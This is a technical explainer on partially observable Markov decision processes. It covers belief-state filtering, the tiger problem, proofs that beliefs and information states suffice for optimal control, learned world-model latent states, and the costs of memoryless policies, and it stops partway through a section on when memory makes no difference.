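# Memory as an approximate belief about hidden state in world models

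## What is a belief about a hidden state?

A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a mathematical model of an agent that must act in a world it can only partly observe. The agent can be anything that receives signals and takes actions, such as a robot, a program or an animal. The theory was developed in operations research, and Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998) brought it into artificial intelligence in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*. Their opening example is a robot in a large office building. The robot has a map, but it sometimes overshoots a turn or fails to move, and it sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner, so it cannot tell where it is from a single observation. Its belief is an estimate, based on everything it has seen and done, of how likely it is to be in each place.

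### Taking the state out of sight

The easier case comes first, in which the agent sees everything. A Markov decision process has a set of states, which are the conditions the world can be in, and a set of actions. Its transition model, T(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that the world moves to state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s. Its reward function, R(s, a), attaches a number to taking that action in that state. The last part is the discount factor γ, a weight below 1 that shrinks a reward for every step the agent has to wait for it. The agent tries to make the expected value of

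r_0 + γ r_1 + γ² r_2 + …

as large as possible. With γ at 0.99, to take an example from Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it comes after 15 steps and 0.84 if it comes after 17. Discounting has the same effect as a chance of 1 − γ, at every step, that the whole business ends there.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. An agent that sees the state therefore doesn't need to remember the past.

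A POMDP keeps all of this and hides the state. In its place the agent receives an observation o, and an observation model, O(o | s′, a), gives the probability of that observation when action a has led to state s′. Different states can produce the same observation. A camera image of a door, as Murphy points out, could come from many places in a building, each of which may call for a different action. So the past matters after all, and the agent has to work from its history,

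h_t = (o_1, a_1, o_2, a_2, …, a_{t−1}, o_t),

which is everything it has observed and done up to time t. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. With the state in view it maps states to actions; in a POMDP it maps histories to actions. The awkward thing about histories is that they get longer at every step, and an agent that runs for a long time cannot go on consulting all of its own.

The belief is a summary of the history. It is the probability of each hidden state given that history:

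b_t(s) = p(s_t = s | h_t).

With four possible states, a belief is four probabilities, one for each state, that add up to 1. "Belief" is a technical term here and implies nothing about minds.

An agent keeps a whole distribution over states because remembering only the likeliest one would discard its uncertainty. Kaelbling and colleagues imagine a robot that is almost certain it is in the northeast corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. If the robot stored only its best guess, it would remember one floor and lose the information that it could be on the other. An agent that keeps track of its uncertainty can try to reduce it, for example by looking for a landmark or reading a sign on the wall.

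### How a belief changes

Suppose the agent holds belief b, takes action a and then observes o. The new belief follows in two steps.

The first is to predict. Before the observation arrives, the agent works out where its action has probably taken the world. The world can reach s′ from any state s that leads there, so the agent adds up the routes, each weighted by how likely its starting point was:

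b̄(s′) = Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The second step brings in the observation. By Bayes' rule, the probability of s′ given the observation is proportional to the probability of the observation given s′, times the probability that s′ had beforehand. The second of these is the prediction b̄(s′). The first is just O(o | s′, a), because once the new state and the action are fixed, the rest of the history makes no difference to what the agent observes. Dividing by the total makes the numbers add up to 1 again:

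b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) b̄(s′) / Σ_x O(o | x, a) b̄(x).

At the start, the agent has no earlier belief to predict from, so it applies the second step to a prior, the probabilities of the states before anything has happened. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) calls the procedure a two-step Bayes filter, and repeating it is known as filtering. Each update uses only the last belief, the last action and the new observation, so the agent can discard the history. Showing that the discarded history was of no use for choosing actions requires a separate proof.

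An example from Kaelbling and colleagues shows both steps. A corridor has four squares in a row; the third from the west is the goal, and the other three look identical. The agent can move east or west. Each move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent the opposite way, except that a move into a wall leaves it where it was. At first the agent gives each of the three non-goal squares probability 1/3. After it moves east, the predicted probabilities for the four squares, from west to east, are 0.067, 0.300, 0.333 and 0.300. The agent then looks and does not see the goal, which rules out the third square. Rescaling the rest gives 0.10, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After a second move east, again with no goal in sight, the belief is 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74. The agent is now fairly confident that it is at the east end, even though it saw the same blank square both times.

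### The tiger problem

The standard example of a POMDP comes from the same paper. An agent stands before two closed doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. Opening the tiger's door gives a reward of −100, and opening the other gives +10. The agent can also listen, which gives a reward of −1. When it listens, it hears a growl from the tiger's side 85% of the time and from the other side 15% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the problem resets with the tiger behind a random door.

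There are only two states here, tiger left and tiger right, so one number describes the belief: the probability p that the tiger is on the left. It starts at 0.5. Listening does not move the tiger, which means that the prediction step leaves p alone and all the work falls to the observation. After one growl from the left,

p = (0.85 × 0.5) / (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

A second growl from the left gives

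p = (0.85 × 0.85) / (0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15) = 0.7225 / 0.745 ≈ 0.97.

If the second growl comes from the right instead, the two cancel and p returns to 0.5. The belief depends only on how many more growls have come from one side than the other, not on their order.

If the agent thinks the tiger is on the left with probability p, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100.

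| Lead of one side, in growls | Belief that the tiger is on that side | Expected reward from opening the other door |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.99 | +9.4 |

Listening gives a reward of −1 whatever the agent believes, so on its last move the agent should open a door only if the expected reward for doing so, 110p − 100, is greater than −1, which requires p to be above 0.90. After one growl the agent is only 85% sure where the tiger is, so it should still leave both doors shut. Two agreeing growls are enough to raise p above 0.90.

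When more moves remain, the calculation is harder because the agent must also consider how much another growl might be worth. With exactly two moves left, the best first move is to listen at every belief, because opening a door resets the tiger's position at random and the agent would have no information for its last move. Over an indefinitely long run with discounting, Kaelbling and colleagues found that the best policy from a fresh start is to listen until one side leads by two growls, and then open the other door. Waiting for a third agreeing growl would make the choice safer, but it adds another penalty of 1 and delays the reward from this round and every later one. If the agent hears growls from the correct side only 65% of the time, the required lead rises to five, which corresponds to a belief of about 0.96.

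Listening doesn't change what is behind the doors, so it is useful only because it changes the agent's belief. The theory has no special category for such actions. Asking for directions and walking down a corridor are both actions that have some effect on the world and some effect on what the agent can infer about it.

### Hidden facts that never change

A hidden state can stay fixed for as long as the agent is in the environment. Murphy gives the example of a video game that randomly generates a new level for each episode. The level's parameters do not change during play, but they are still hidden state, because they determine what every action does and the player never sees them directly.

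The odds of a slot machine are also a hidden state. The machine pays out at a fixed rate that the player does not know, so each pull changes only the player's belief about that rate. If the player starts by treating all rates between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after three wins and a loss the expected rate is two thirds. The full belief is a curve over the possible rates, and its shape depends only on the counts of wins and losses.

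The general method is to add whatever the agent does not know about the rules, θ, to the ordinary state, s. The new state is the pair (s, θ), where θ stays the same from each step to the next. *Estimation and Control Using Sampling-Based Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2018) states that adding the unknown parameters to the state turns a decision process with partly unknown transitions into a POMDP. *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search* (2012) uses the same idea with the transition probabilities themselves as the hidden quantity. Each candidate set of probabilities becomes more or less probable depending on how well it accounts for the history. Ross, Chaib-draa and Pineau (2007), in *Bayes-Adaptive POMDPs*, extended the method to worlds where the ordinary state is also hidden. The belief then covers the state and the rules together, and, as *Bayesian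 Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, a Bayesian filter can still track it.

The tiger problem shows how the two kinds of uncertainty interact. Suppose the agent does not know how accurate its hearing is, and gives equal odds to 85% and 65%. After it hears two growls from the left, the probability that the tiger is on the left rises to 0.89. It would have risen to 0.97 if the agent had been sure of 85% accuracy. The probability that its hearing is 85% accurate also rises, from 0.50 to 0.58, because more accurate hearing is more likely to place both growls on the same side. Since 0.89 is just under the threshold of 0.90 for opening a door on the last move, this agent should listen again, while an agent sure of its 85% accuracy would open a door.

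On this account, learning how an environment works is ordinary belief updating. The correct rule must be among the candidates from the start, because the update only multiplies and rescales probabilities, so it can't raise a probability of zero.

### World models, latent states and memory

The filter requires T and O. The tiger problem specifies both, but nobody has written them down for a robot with a camera in a kitchen, where there are too many possible states to list. Even with an exact model, finding the best policy would be hard. *Belief-State Engine* cites the standard results that finding it exactly is PSPACE-hard over a fixed number of steps, so no efficient solution is known, and undecidable over an unlimited number, so no algorithm can solve every case. In practice, agents that cope with partial observation therefore mostly learn a substitute for the exact belief.

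One source of such a substitute is a world model, a learned model that predicts how the environment will change under the agent's actions. The idea goes back at least to Kenneth Craik, who proposed in 1943 that organisms carry working models of the world and try out actions on them. The term is now used so broadly that *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on its meaning. This report uses a definition close to the functional one in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026): given a history and some candidate actions, a world model predicts how the relevant parts of the environment may evolve, whether in pixels, objects or any other form. A program that generates good-looking video does not necessarily qualify, because the video may not show what a robot's actions would do. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026) distinguishes the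 world model, which predicts what follows from an action, from the agent, which picks the action.

The latent state, z_t, is the internal summary from which a world model predicts and an agent acts. Usually it is a list of some hundreds or thousands of numbers inside a neural network. Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models Under Sufficiency Constraints*, writes it as

z_t = φ(h_t),

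where φ is a learned function of the history, and adds a learned rule, p(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t), for how it evolves under action. It is easy to confuse z_t with s_t. The hidden state s_t belongs to the environment, and z_t is inside the agent. Many networks compute z_t step by step, from the previous latent state, the last action and the new observation. Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, set this update beside the belief filter and point out that the two have the same form: old summary, action and observation in, new summary out. The resemblance goes no further than that by itself. Nothing in the form of the update makes the numbers in z_t probabilities of anything, and what they come to represent depends on training.

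Memory is any information from before the current observation that the agent's predictions or choices depend on, wherever it is stored. This is broader than the everyday sense of recalling an episode, and close to the view in *Memory systems*, a chapter of a neuroscience textbook, that memory is fundamentally a matter of keeping track of state. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) describes a memory function, equivalent to φ, that condenses the history into a list of numbers. Memory can also be stored outside a network's running state. An agent can keep its last few camera frames and process them together, or write notes to an outside store and look them up later. *Belief Memory* (2026) treats outside stores, too, as approximations to b_t.

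The best long-run policy for the tiger problem needs very little memory. The agent can keep a tally of how many more growls it has heard from one side than the other, and open a door when the lead reaches two. It never computes a probability, but the tally is a z_t that in this case determines the belief b_t exactly. Anyone who knows the problem can convert a lead of one into a probability of 0.85 that the tiger is on that side, and a lead of two into 0.97.

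Learned world models offer no such guarantee. Both z_t and b_t are functions of the same history, but the environment's probabilities determine b_t, while z_t depends on training. Kim argues that the latent state can still be viewed as an approximation to the belief under limited capacity and data, and concludes that memory is "a theoretical necessity, not merely an engineering convenience." Whether that is right depends on how much of the belief p(s_t | h_t) can be recovered from a trained model's latent state φ(h_t), and on whether an agent must represent the belief in any form to act well.

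## Why can a belief stand in for the whole history?

An agent that filters keeps only its current belief and discards its history at every step. In any POMDP, the best policy that uses only this belief has the same expected reward as the best policy that uses everything the agent has seen and done, provided the agent computes the belief from the true T and O.

The result dates from the 1960s. Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, recast the partially observed problem as a fully observed one with the belief as the state. In the same year, Striebel defined sufficient statistics for control, which are summaries of the past that keep everything needed to choose actions. Tang, Subramanian and Teneketzis (2024), in *Information Compression in Dynamic Games*, also list 1964 work by Shiryaev on such statistics. Smallwood and Sondik (1973), in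 *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon*, worked out the shape of the value function, which gives the most reward an agent can expect from each belief onwards.

### The proof

The control theorist Aditya Mahajan sets out the steps in *Introduction*, a chapter on POMDPs in a set of course notes. They begin with the full history. The history can itself serve as the state of a decision process, because the next history is just the present one with an action and an observation added. Let V_n(h) be the most an agent can expect to earn in its n remaining moves after history h, with V_0 = 0. Then

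V_n(h) = max_a { E[r | h, a] + γ Σ_o P(o | h, a) V_{n−1}(h, a, o) }.

The right-hand side depends on the history only through the expected reward, the probability of each observation, and the value of what comes after. If the belief determines all three, the rest of the history is irrelevant.

The belief has to be independent of the agent's policy, the rule that chooses its actions, and it is, even though those actions are part of the history. The policy depends only on the history, so the probability that it picks a given action is the same whatever the hidden state. That probability multiplies every state's probability equally and cancels when the update rescales them. Two agents with the same history therefore hold the same belief, even if their policies differ. The cancellation would fail if someone who could see the hidden state were choosing the actions, because the actions would then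 be clues to that state.

The expected reward is an average over states, weighted by the belief:

E[r | h, a] = Σ_s b(s) R(s, a).

The probability of the next observation also needs only b:

P(o | h, a) = Σ_s′ O(o | s′, a) Σ_s T(s′ | s, a) b(s).

The filter divides by this number in its second step. Once o arrives, the filter turns b, a and o into exactly one new belief. So b and a together fix the probability of every possible next belief.

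The rest of the proof is by induction on the number of moves left. With no moves left, every history is worth zero. Suppose that any two histories with the same belief are worth the same with n − 1 moves left. If two histories share a belief with n moves left, each action has the same expected reward and the same chance of each observation after either history. After the same action and observation, the two histories again share a belief, so by assumption they are worth the same from there. Each action is therefore worth the same after both histories, and the same action is best. The result extends to a run that never ends because discounting limits the effect of later rewards. If no reward is larger than R_max in size, everything after the first n moves changes the value by at most γ^n R_max / (1 − γ), which shrinks towards zero as n grows.

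In the tiger problem, an agent that has heard two growls from the left and an agent that has heard left, right, left, left both believe with probability 0.97 that the tiger is on the left. For both, opening the right-hand door has an expected reward of 6.7, and if they listen again, the next growl will come from the left with probability 0.83. Remembering the growl from the right would not improve any of the second agent's decisions.

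Beliefs thus form a Markov decision process in which the agent always sees the state, because the state is its own belief. Kaelbling and colleagues remark that the reward in this process looks odd, since the agent seems to be rewarded merely for believing that it is in a good place. This is not a problem if the model is right, because the belief then gives the true probability of being in each place. With a wrong model, however, the agent can expect rewards that it will not get.

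The drawback is that we can't go through beliefs one by one, as we can with a short list of states. Even with two hidden states, the belief can be any number from 0 to 1.

### Why the value function is convex

The shape of the value function makes this continuum easier to handle. In the tiger problem with one move left, the expected reward of each action is a straight line in p, the probability that the tiger is on the left: 110p − 100 for opening the right-hand door, 10 − 110p for opening the left-hand door and −1 for listening. The agent picks the action with the highest expected reward, so the value function falls from 10 at p = 0 to −1 at p = 0.10, stays flat until p = 0.90 and climbs back to 10 at p = 1.

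With more moves left, a complete plan is a tree that starts with an action and then gives a further action for each thing the agent might observe, until the moves run out. From a known state s, a plan has an expected total, V_plan(s). From a belief, the plan is worth Σ_s b(s) V_plan(s), which is again linear in b. The value function at each belief is the highest of these linear functions. The maximum of linear functions is convex, meaning that it never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points. With two moves left, the tiger problem has 27 plans. Kaelbling and colleagues found that only five are ever the best choice, so the value function has five straight segments. Smallwood and Sondik proved that the value function is convex and piecewise linear for any finite number of moves. With unlimited moves, it remains convex but may have infinitely many segments. Åström returned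 to convexity in a four-page sequel, *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information II* (1969).

Convexity also means that free information never hurts on average. New evidence moves a belief up or down, but "posterior beliefs average out to the prior belief" (*Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information*, 2019). If the value function is convex, its average over the new beliefs is therefore at least its value at the old one, and the difference is the value of the information.

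Suppose an agent with one move left is 85% sure that the tiger is on the left, and it then hears an extra growl without penalty. With probability 0.745 the growl comes from the left, and opening the right-hand door becomes worth 6.7. Otherwise the belief falls back to 0.5, and the agent's best move is to listen, which is worth −1. The average is 4.7, compared with −1 without the extra growl. The same growl is worth nothing to an agent whose belief is 0.5, because it would move the belief only to 0.15 or 0.85, and the agent would keep both doors shut at either. An extra observation has value only if the value function bends between the beliefs it could lead to, which here means that the observation could change the agent's best move.

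### Summaries that are not beliefs

Nothing in the induction required the summary to consist of probabilities. It required the summary to fix the expected reward and the chances of its own next value. Control theorists call any summary with these properties an information state. Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observed Systems*, define it by two conditions on z_t = φ(h_t). The reward condition is

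E[r_t | h_t, a_t] = E[r_t | z_t, a_t],

and the self-prediction condition is

P(z_{t+1} | h_t, a_t) = P(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t).

An agent that chooses its actions from any such summary can provably do as well as one that uses the whole history. *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) presents the same result for agents that run indefinitely and update their summary one step at a time.

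Neither condition is enough alone. A summary that always equals 7 satisfies the self-prediction condition but is useless. Now suppose an agent reads a code, walks down a long corridor where no action brings any reward, and must type the code at the far end. A summary that stayed blank in the corridor and held the code only at the keypad would satisfy the reward condition at every step. But it would fail the self-prediction condition one step before the keypad, because the next summary can be predicted from the history but not from the blank summary. To satisfy both conditions, the summary must hold the code all the way down the corridor.

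Self-prediction can be awkward to check, so Subramanian and colleagues offer a stricter substitute with two conditions. The agent must be able to update the summary from its last value, the last action and the new observation, and the summary must predict the next observation as well as the full history does. Together these conditions imply self-prediction, but the reverse is not true. For example, if a television shows static that never affects the reward, directly or indirectly, a summary can leave out the static and still be an information state, although it cannot predict what the agent will see on the screen.

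The belief meets the stricter version, and so, trivially, does the complete history. A short window of recent observations usually fails even the weaker version. If the tiger agent remembers only the last two growls, it cannot distinguish four growls on the left (a belief of 0.999 that the tiger is there) from two on the right followed by two on the left (a belief of 0.5).

Some problems have an information state much simpler than the belief. Subramanian and colleagues give the example of a machine whose wear is hidden until somebody pays to inspect it. The operator needs to know only the machine's condition after the last inspection or repair and the time since then. Computing a belief would also require the probabilities of wear, but the operator can record these two facts without knowing those probabilities. A standard learning algorithm can then learn by trial and error what to do for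 each pair of facts.

A single best estimate is enough when the state moves by a linear rule, the sensors respond linearly, all the noise is Gaussian and the cost is quadratic. The belief is then a bell curve, described by its mean and variance. The Kalman filter, the standard procedure for such systems, updates both, but the variance does not depend on the sensor readings. Beliefs based on histories of the same length therefore differ only in their means. For example, if the cost is the squared distance from a target at zero, its expected value is the square of the mean plus the variance, which is already known. A single estimate would fail for the robot that cannot tell the fourth floor from the seventh, because the average of the two is a place between floors, where the robot certainly is not.

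### Counting growls

The tally in the tiger problem is an information state too. Let k be the number of growls heard from the left minus the number from the right since a door last opened. If the tiger is on the left, each left growl has probability 0.85 and each right growl 0.15; if it is on the right, the numbers swap. Dividing the probability of the whole sequence under "tiger right" by its probability under "tiger left" cancels every opposing pair of growls and leaves (0.15/0.85)^k. Since the two positions are equally likely at the start,

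p = 1 / (1 + (0.15/0.85)^k).

Each value of k gives a different p, so k and p determine each other. The count satisfies the reward condition because k determines p. It satisfies self-prediction because, while the agent listens, k rises by one with probability 0.85p + 0.15(1 − p) and otherwise falls by one. Opening a door resets k to zero. The agent must also ignore the sound immediately after opening a door, because it is random in this problem.

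The count is a whole number and can be negative, unlike a probability. An agent can keep the count without knowing how accurate its hearing is, because the accuracy affects only how it should act on the count. With 65% accuracy, the agent would count the same way, but a lead of two would mean a belief of 0.78 instead of 0.97.

That holds as long as the accuracy is fixed and known. If the agent is unsure whether its hearing is 85% or 65% accurate, k alone is no longer enough. With equal odds on the two accuracies, two left growls and no right ones give a belief of 0.89, as before. Three left growls and one right one give only 0.86, although k is again 2, because the disagreement is evidence of poor hearing. Since the accuracy is now part of the hidden state, the agent has to keep separate totals of left and right growls.

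### States built from predictions

Predictive state representations, which Littman, Sutton and Singh proposed in 2001, are a family of information states that do not use a hidden state. They describe the present only by the probabilities of future observations. The basic unit is a test, which pairs a sequence of actions with the observations that would count as success. A test's prediction is the probability of seeing those observations if the agent takes those actions.

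In the tiger problem, a single test, listening and hearing a growl from the left, is enough to recover the belief exactly. If p is the believed probability that the tiger is on the left, the predicted probability of hearing that growl after listening is q = 0.15 + 0.7p, which can be solved for p.

| Left growls minus right growls (k) | Belief that the tiger is on the left (p) | Probability that the next growl comes from the left (q) |
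|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| −1 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 |

An agent that tracked q would have no variable for a tiger, only a forecast of what it will hear.

In a problem with n hidden states, an agent never needs more than n tests to predict the results of all the others. A test has some chance of success u(s) from each state s, so its predicted chance of success after any history is Σ_s b(s) u(s), where b(s) is the probability the belief assigns to s. Each test can therefore be written as a list of n numbers. At most n such lists can be linearly independent, and the prediction for any other test is a weighted sum of the predictions for those. Subramanian and colleagues note that these representations predict observations but not necessarily rewards. If the agent does not observe its reward, the reward condition needs a separate check.

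Crutchfield and Young had arrived at a related idea in 1989, in the physics of complex systems. They put two pasts in the same "causal state" if both give the same probabilities for everything that can follow. For example, a signal of zeros and ones might contain ones only in pairs, with a fair coin toss after each zero or completed pair determining whether a zero or a new pair comes next. This signal has unlimited possible pasts but only two causal states. In one, a pair is half finished and the next symbol must be a one. In the other, no pair is open and the next symbol depends on the coin. Their definition covers signals that nobody acts on, and it aims for the smallest set of states that still predicts the signal. In 2009, Castro and colleagues proposed a counterpart for POMDPs that treats two beliefs as equivalent if every course of action gives the same probabilities of future observations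 and rewards from both.

### What a learned latent state can match

A world model's training data contain observations, actions and perhaps rewards, but usually no hidden states. These data cannot show that the true states are called "tiger left" and "tiger right", and a model with two unnamed states would fit them equally well. A network might store k, −k, 3k + 7, or a pattern over several hundred numbers from which k can be calculated. All of these match the belief up to recoding, meaning that one fixed function converts the network's summary into the belief and another converts it back.

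In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) build this freedom into their definition of a belief state. They define it as any function of the past that predicts the whole future as well as the past itself does, with no mention of hidden states. Their setting is sequences of tokens, the units of text or other data that a language model processes. They prove that a latent state is a belief state if it gives the exact probabilities of the next token and, together with that token, predicts the next latent state. The next latent state then gives the probabilities of the following token, and the same two steps repeat to the end of the sequence. These requirements closely parallel the stricter pair from Subramanian and colleagues.

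Adlakha and colleagues (2012) also required an information state to predict the hidden state. This rules out some summaries that are good enough for acting. Suppose the tiger may be orange or white, and its colour affects neither the growls nor the rewards. The problem now has four hidden states and the belief has four probabilities, but the growl count is still enough to follow the best policy. Because no experiment could tell an orange tiger from a white one, a latent state doesn't need to represent them separately.

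Whether two beliefs can be distinguished depends on which experiments the agent can perform. Suppose a coin may be fair, two-headed or two-tailed, and an agent can flip it once before somebody replaces it. One agent knows that the coin is fair. Another knows that both faces are the same, but not which face. Their beliefs have no state in common, but both give heads a probability of one half, so a summary made for prediction can treat them alike. If each agent can flip the coin twice before it is replaced, their predictions differ. The first agent gives the two flips a one-half probability of matching, while the second is certain that they will match.

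A summary that predicts every possible future observation determines the belief only up to the distinctions that observations can reveal. The full belief also keeps the remaining distinctions, which is useful when a reward depends on them. Kim restates the standard result that an exact belief is enough to compute optimal values for any reward defined on the hidden state. For example, if someone later offers a prize for guessing whether a coin is fair, the belief gives the probability that it is, while a summary trained only to forecast a single flip may not distinguish a fair coin from a biased one.

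Being able to recover the belief from a latent state is only limited evidence that the network has summarised the history. The complete history determines the belief exactly, so a network that stored every observation and action would also pass this test.

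## What does an agent lose if it has no memory?

An agent that keeps its belief can do as well as one that keeps its whole history, but this does not show that an agent with no memory does worse. Kim nevertheless infers from it that memory is necessary. Proving that would require finding something that an agent with no memory cannot do.

An agent without memory cannot act differently after two histories that end in the same observation. This is often harmless because the same action is best after both. The harm comes from aliasing, which means treating two histories as the same when they require different predictions or actions.

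### Two states that look the same

The standard example comes from Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan's 1994 paper, *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*. The world has two hidden states, 1 and 2, which produce the same observation, and the agent has two actions, A and B. In state 1, B earns a reward of R and moves the world to state 2, while A earns −R and leaves the state unchanged. In state 2, A earns R and moves the world to state 1, while B earns −R and leaves the state unchanged.

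The world is therefore always in state 1 after action A and in state 2 after action B. An agent that remembers its last action knows the state and should now take the other action. Without memory, an agent sees the same observation at every step and cannot tell which action to take next.

If R = 1 and the discount factor γ is 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step has a discounted total of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The first step contributes 1 and all later steps together contribute 9.

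A deterministic memoryless policy must always choose A or always choose B, because there is only one observation. Suppose it always chooses A. If the world starts in state 2, the agent earns 1 once and then −1 forever, for a total of 1 − 9 = −8. If the world starts in state 1, the agent earns −1 at every step, for a total of −10.

An agent that tosses a fair coin at every step is right half the time on average, so its expected total is 0. An agent that alternates between A and B may get the first action wrong, but every later action will be right, so its total is either 8 (−1 + 9) or 10. It needs one bit of memory to record its last action. An agent that sees the state is always right and gets 10.

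| Policy | Total if the first action is wrong | Total if the first action is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same action | −10 | −8 | −9 |
| Alternate (one bit of memory) | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| See the state | cannot happen | 10 | 10 |

A fair coin has an expected total reward of 0 from either starting state, and no biased coin does better when the two starting states are equally likely. Suppose the agent picks A with probability p at every step. After the first step, it is right whenever its action differs from the previous one. This happens with probability 2p(1 − p), so its expected reward per step is −(1 − 2p)², which is 0 for a fair coin and negative for any other. An agent that sees the state earns 10 points more than the coin on average, and an agent with one bit of memory recovers 9 of them. It still loses the other point because it cannot see the state at the first step.

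One can also trace the loss to individual actions. Let V*(h) be the most an agent can expect to earn after history h, and Q*(h, a) the most it can expect if its next action is a. The difference between them is the price of choosing a, which is zero for a best action and positive for any other. For any policy,

best expected total − policy's expected total = Σ_t γ^t E[V*(h_t) − Q*(h_t, a_t)],

where t counts from 0 and the average runs over the histories that the policy itself produces. The formula holds because Q*(h_t, a_t) is the expected value of r_t + γV*(h_{t+1}), so that in the sum all the V* terms cancel except the first.

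In the example, an agent that can work out the state can expect 10 from then on. A wrong action earns −1 and delays that 10 by a step, which reduces it to 9. The total is then 8, so each wrong action loses 2. Every agent has to guess its first action, so that step adds no loss. A fixed action is wrong at every later step and loses 2 × 9 = 18, which is the gap between 9 and −9. Flipping a coin is wrong half the time and loses 9.

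Singh and colleagues use the example to show that an agent can lose an arbitrarily large amount of reward by confusing just two states. Even if its first action happens to be right, an agent that always takes the same action earns 2γR/(1 − γ) less than one that sees the state, or 18R less when γ is 0.9, and R can be any size. The unlimited size of the loss is less dramatic than it sounds, because multiplying every reward by ten also multiplies every total by ten. It matters more that from the second step on, the agent that repeats one action earns the lowest possible reward at every step, while an agent with one bit of memory would earn the highest.

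Lacking memory also hurts an agent in the tiger problem, though less severely. An agent that acts only on its latest growl is never sure enough to open a door, so its best policy is to listen forever, for a reward of −1 per move. An agent that counts the growls from each side and opens a door once one side has two more than the other needs about 2.7 growls per round and earns an average reward of about +1.1 per move.

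### How good can a memoryless policy be?

The two-state example is a worst case, designed so that an agent without memory does badly. Memoryless policies are simple to run and need no model of the hidden state, so researchers have studied them for decades in the hope that they do better on ordinary problems.

Littman proved in 1994 that finding the best deterministic memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method stays fast on every problem as the problems grow. This is still easier than finding the best policy overall, which is PSPACE-hard. The problem is hard because the choices interact. The probability of each hidden state given only the latest observation depends on the agent's policy, whereas the probability given the whole history does not. In the two-state example, an agent that always takes A is in state 1 from the second step on, where A is the wrong action. van Zuijlen and Antunes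 (2025), in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, deal with this by improving the policy one time step at a time and recalculating before they move to the next. Their method never makes the policy worse, but it can stop at a policy that is not the best, even though no single change would improve it.

Tossing a coin beat any fixed action in the two-state example, and random choice can also win in less artificial problems. Williams and Singh, in *Experimental Results on Learning Stochastic Memoryless Policies*, tested a method for learning random policies from Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan's *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*. One test was a queue with three servers, each fastest at one type of job. The agent saw the type of the next job but not how busy the servers were. Always sending each job to its fastest server placed only 87%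 of jobs, because the server for the most common type kept filling up. The learned policy randomly sent about a quarter of the jobs of that type to other servers and placed 95% of all jobs.

Researchers still disagree about how general this advantage of random policies is, and van Zuijlen and Antunes doubt that it is general at all. Much depends on whether the agent has a clock. If the task has a fixed length and a policy may use different rules at different time steps, some deterministic policy is always at least as good as any random one. This is because, when all the other rules stay fixed, the expected total reward is linear in the action probabilities for one observation at one time step, so the agent can put all the probability on the best action there and lose nothing. Without a clock, the same probabilities apply at every step, and the total can be highest at an intermediate probability,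 as −(1 − 2p)² is at p = 1/2. But a clock is itself a form of memory. Singh and colleagues excluded policies that use one from their study because they require "the memory of time elapsed", and in the two-state problem an agent can alternate using only a clock that tells odd steps from even ones.

Cohen and Parmentier (2022) report the most favourable evidence for memoryless policies in *Future memories are not needed for large classes of POMDPs*. They computed the best such policies for a large public library of POMDPs and found that, in 60% of the problems, these policies came within 20% of the best policy that uses the whole history. The policies ignore past observations but may change with the time step, so the agents were not entirely memoryless.

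Loch and Singh (1998), in *Using Eligibility Traces to Find the Best Memoryless Policy*, studied memoryless policies that also couldn't use the time step. In one maze, the agent saw only the eight squares around it. The policy they found needed 416 steps in total to reach the goal from all 46 starting squares, while an agent that knew its position would have needed 404. In a simulated office with 89 states and unreliable sensors, their memoryless policy reached the goal in 77% of trials, compared with 44.6% for a policy other researchers had computed from beliefs. This is weak evidence against using beliefs, because the best policy based on exact beliefs can't do worse than a memoryless one. The 44.6% reflects how rough the approximate planning was. The result does show that a memoryless policy may be more useful when a better policy is too hard to compute.

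A smaller maze gave the opposite result. It has 11 squares, with a reward of +1 in one corner and a penalty of −1 in the square directly below it, and the agent senses only whether there are walls to its left and right. Three squares look alike to the agent. In one of them, next to the penalty, it should move north, and in another, in the top left corner, it should move east. The best deterministic memoryless policy moves north in all three, so in the corner the agent keeps walking into the wall until a random slip moves it out.

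| Policy in the 11-square maze | Average reward per step |
|---|---|
| Best deterministic memoryless policy | 0.024 |
| Random memoryless policy learned by Williams and Singh | 0.047 |
| Best policy using the current and the previous observation | 0.112 |
| Policy computed from beliefs | 0.12 |

Allowing random choices doubles the reward of an agent without memory, and letting it remember one past observation more than quadruples the reward. Loch and Singh confirmed the figures for deterministic policies by trying all 4,096 without memory and all of the about one million with one past observation. Adding a second past observation did not increase the reward further.

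### When memory makes no difference

By the loss formula, a memoryless policy loses nothing exactly when it picks a best action after every history it can reach. This can happen in two simple ways.

The observation may reveal the state. A chessboard shows where every piece is, and apart from a few rules about repetition and castling, it does not matter how the pieces got there.

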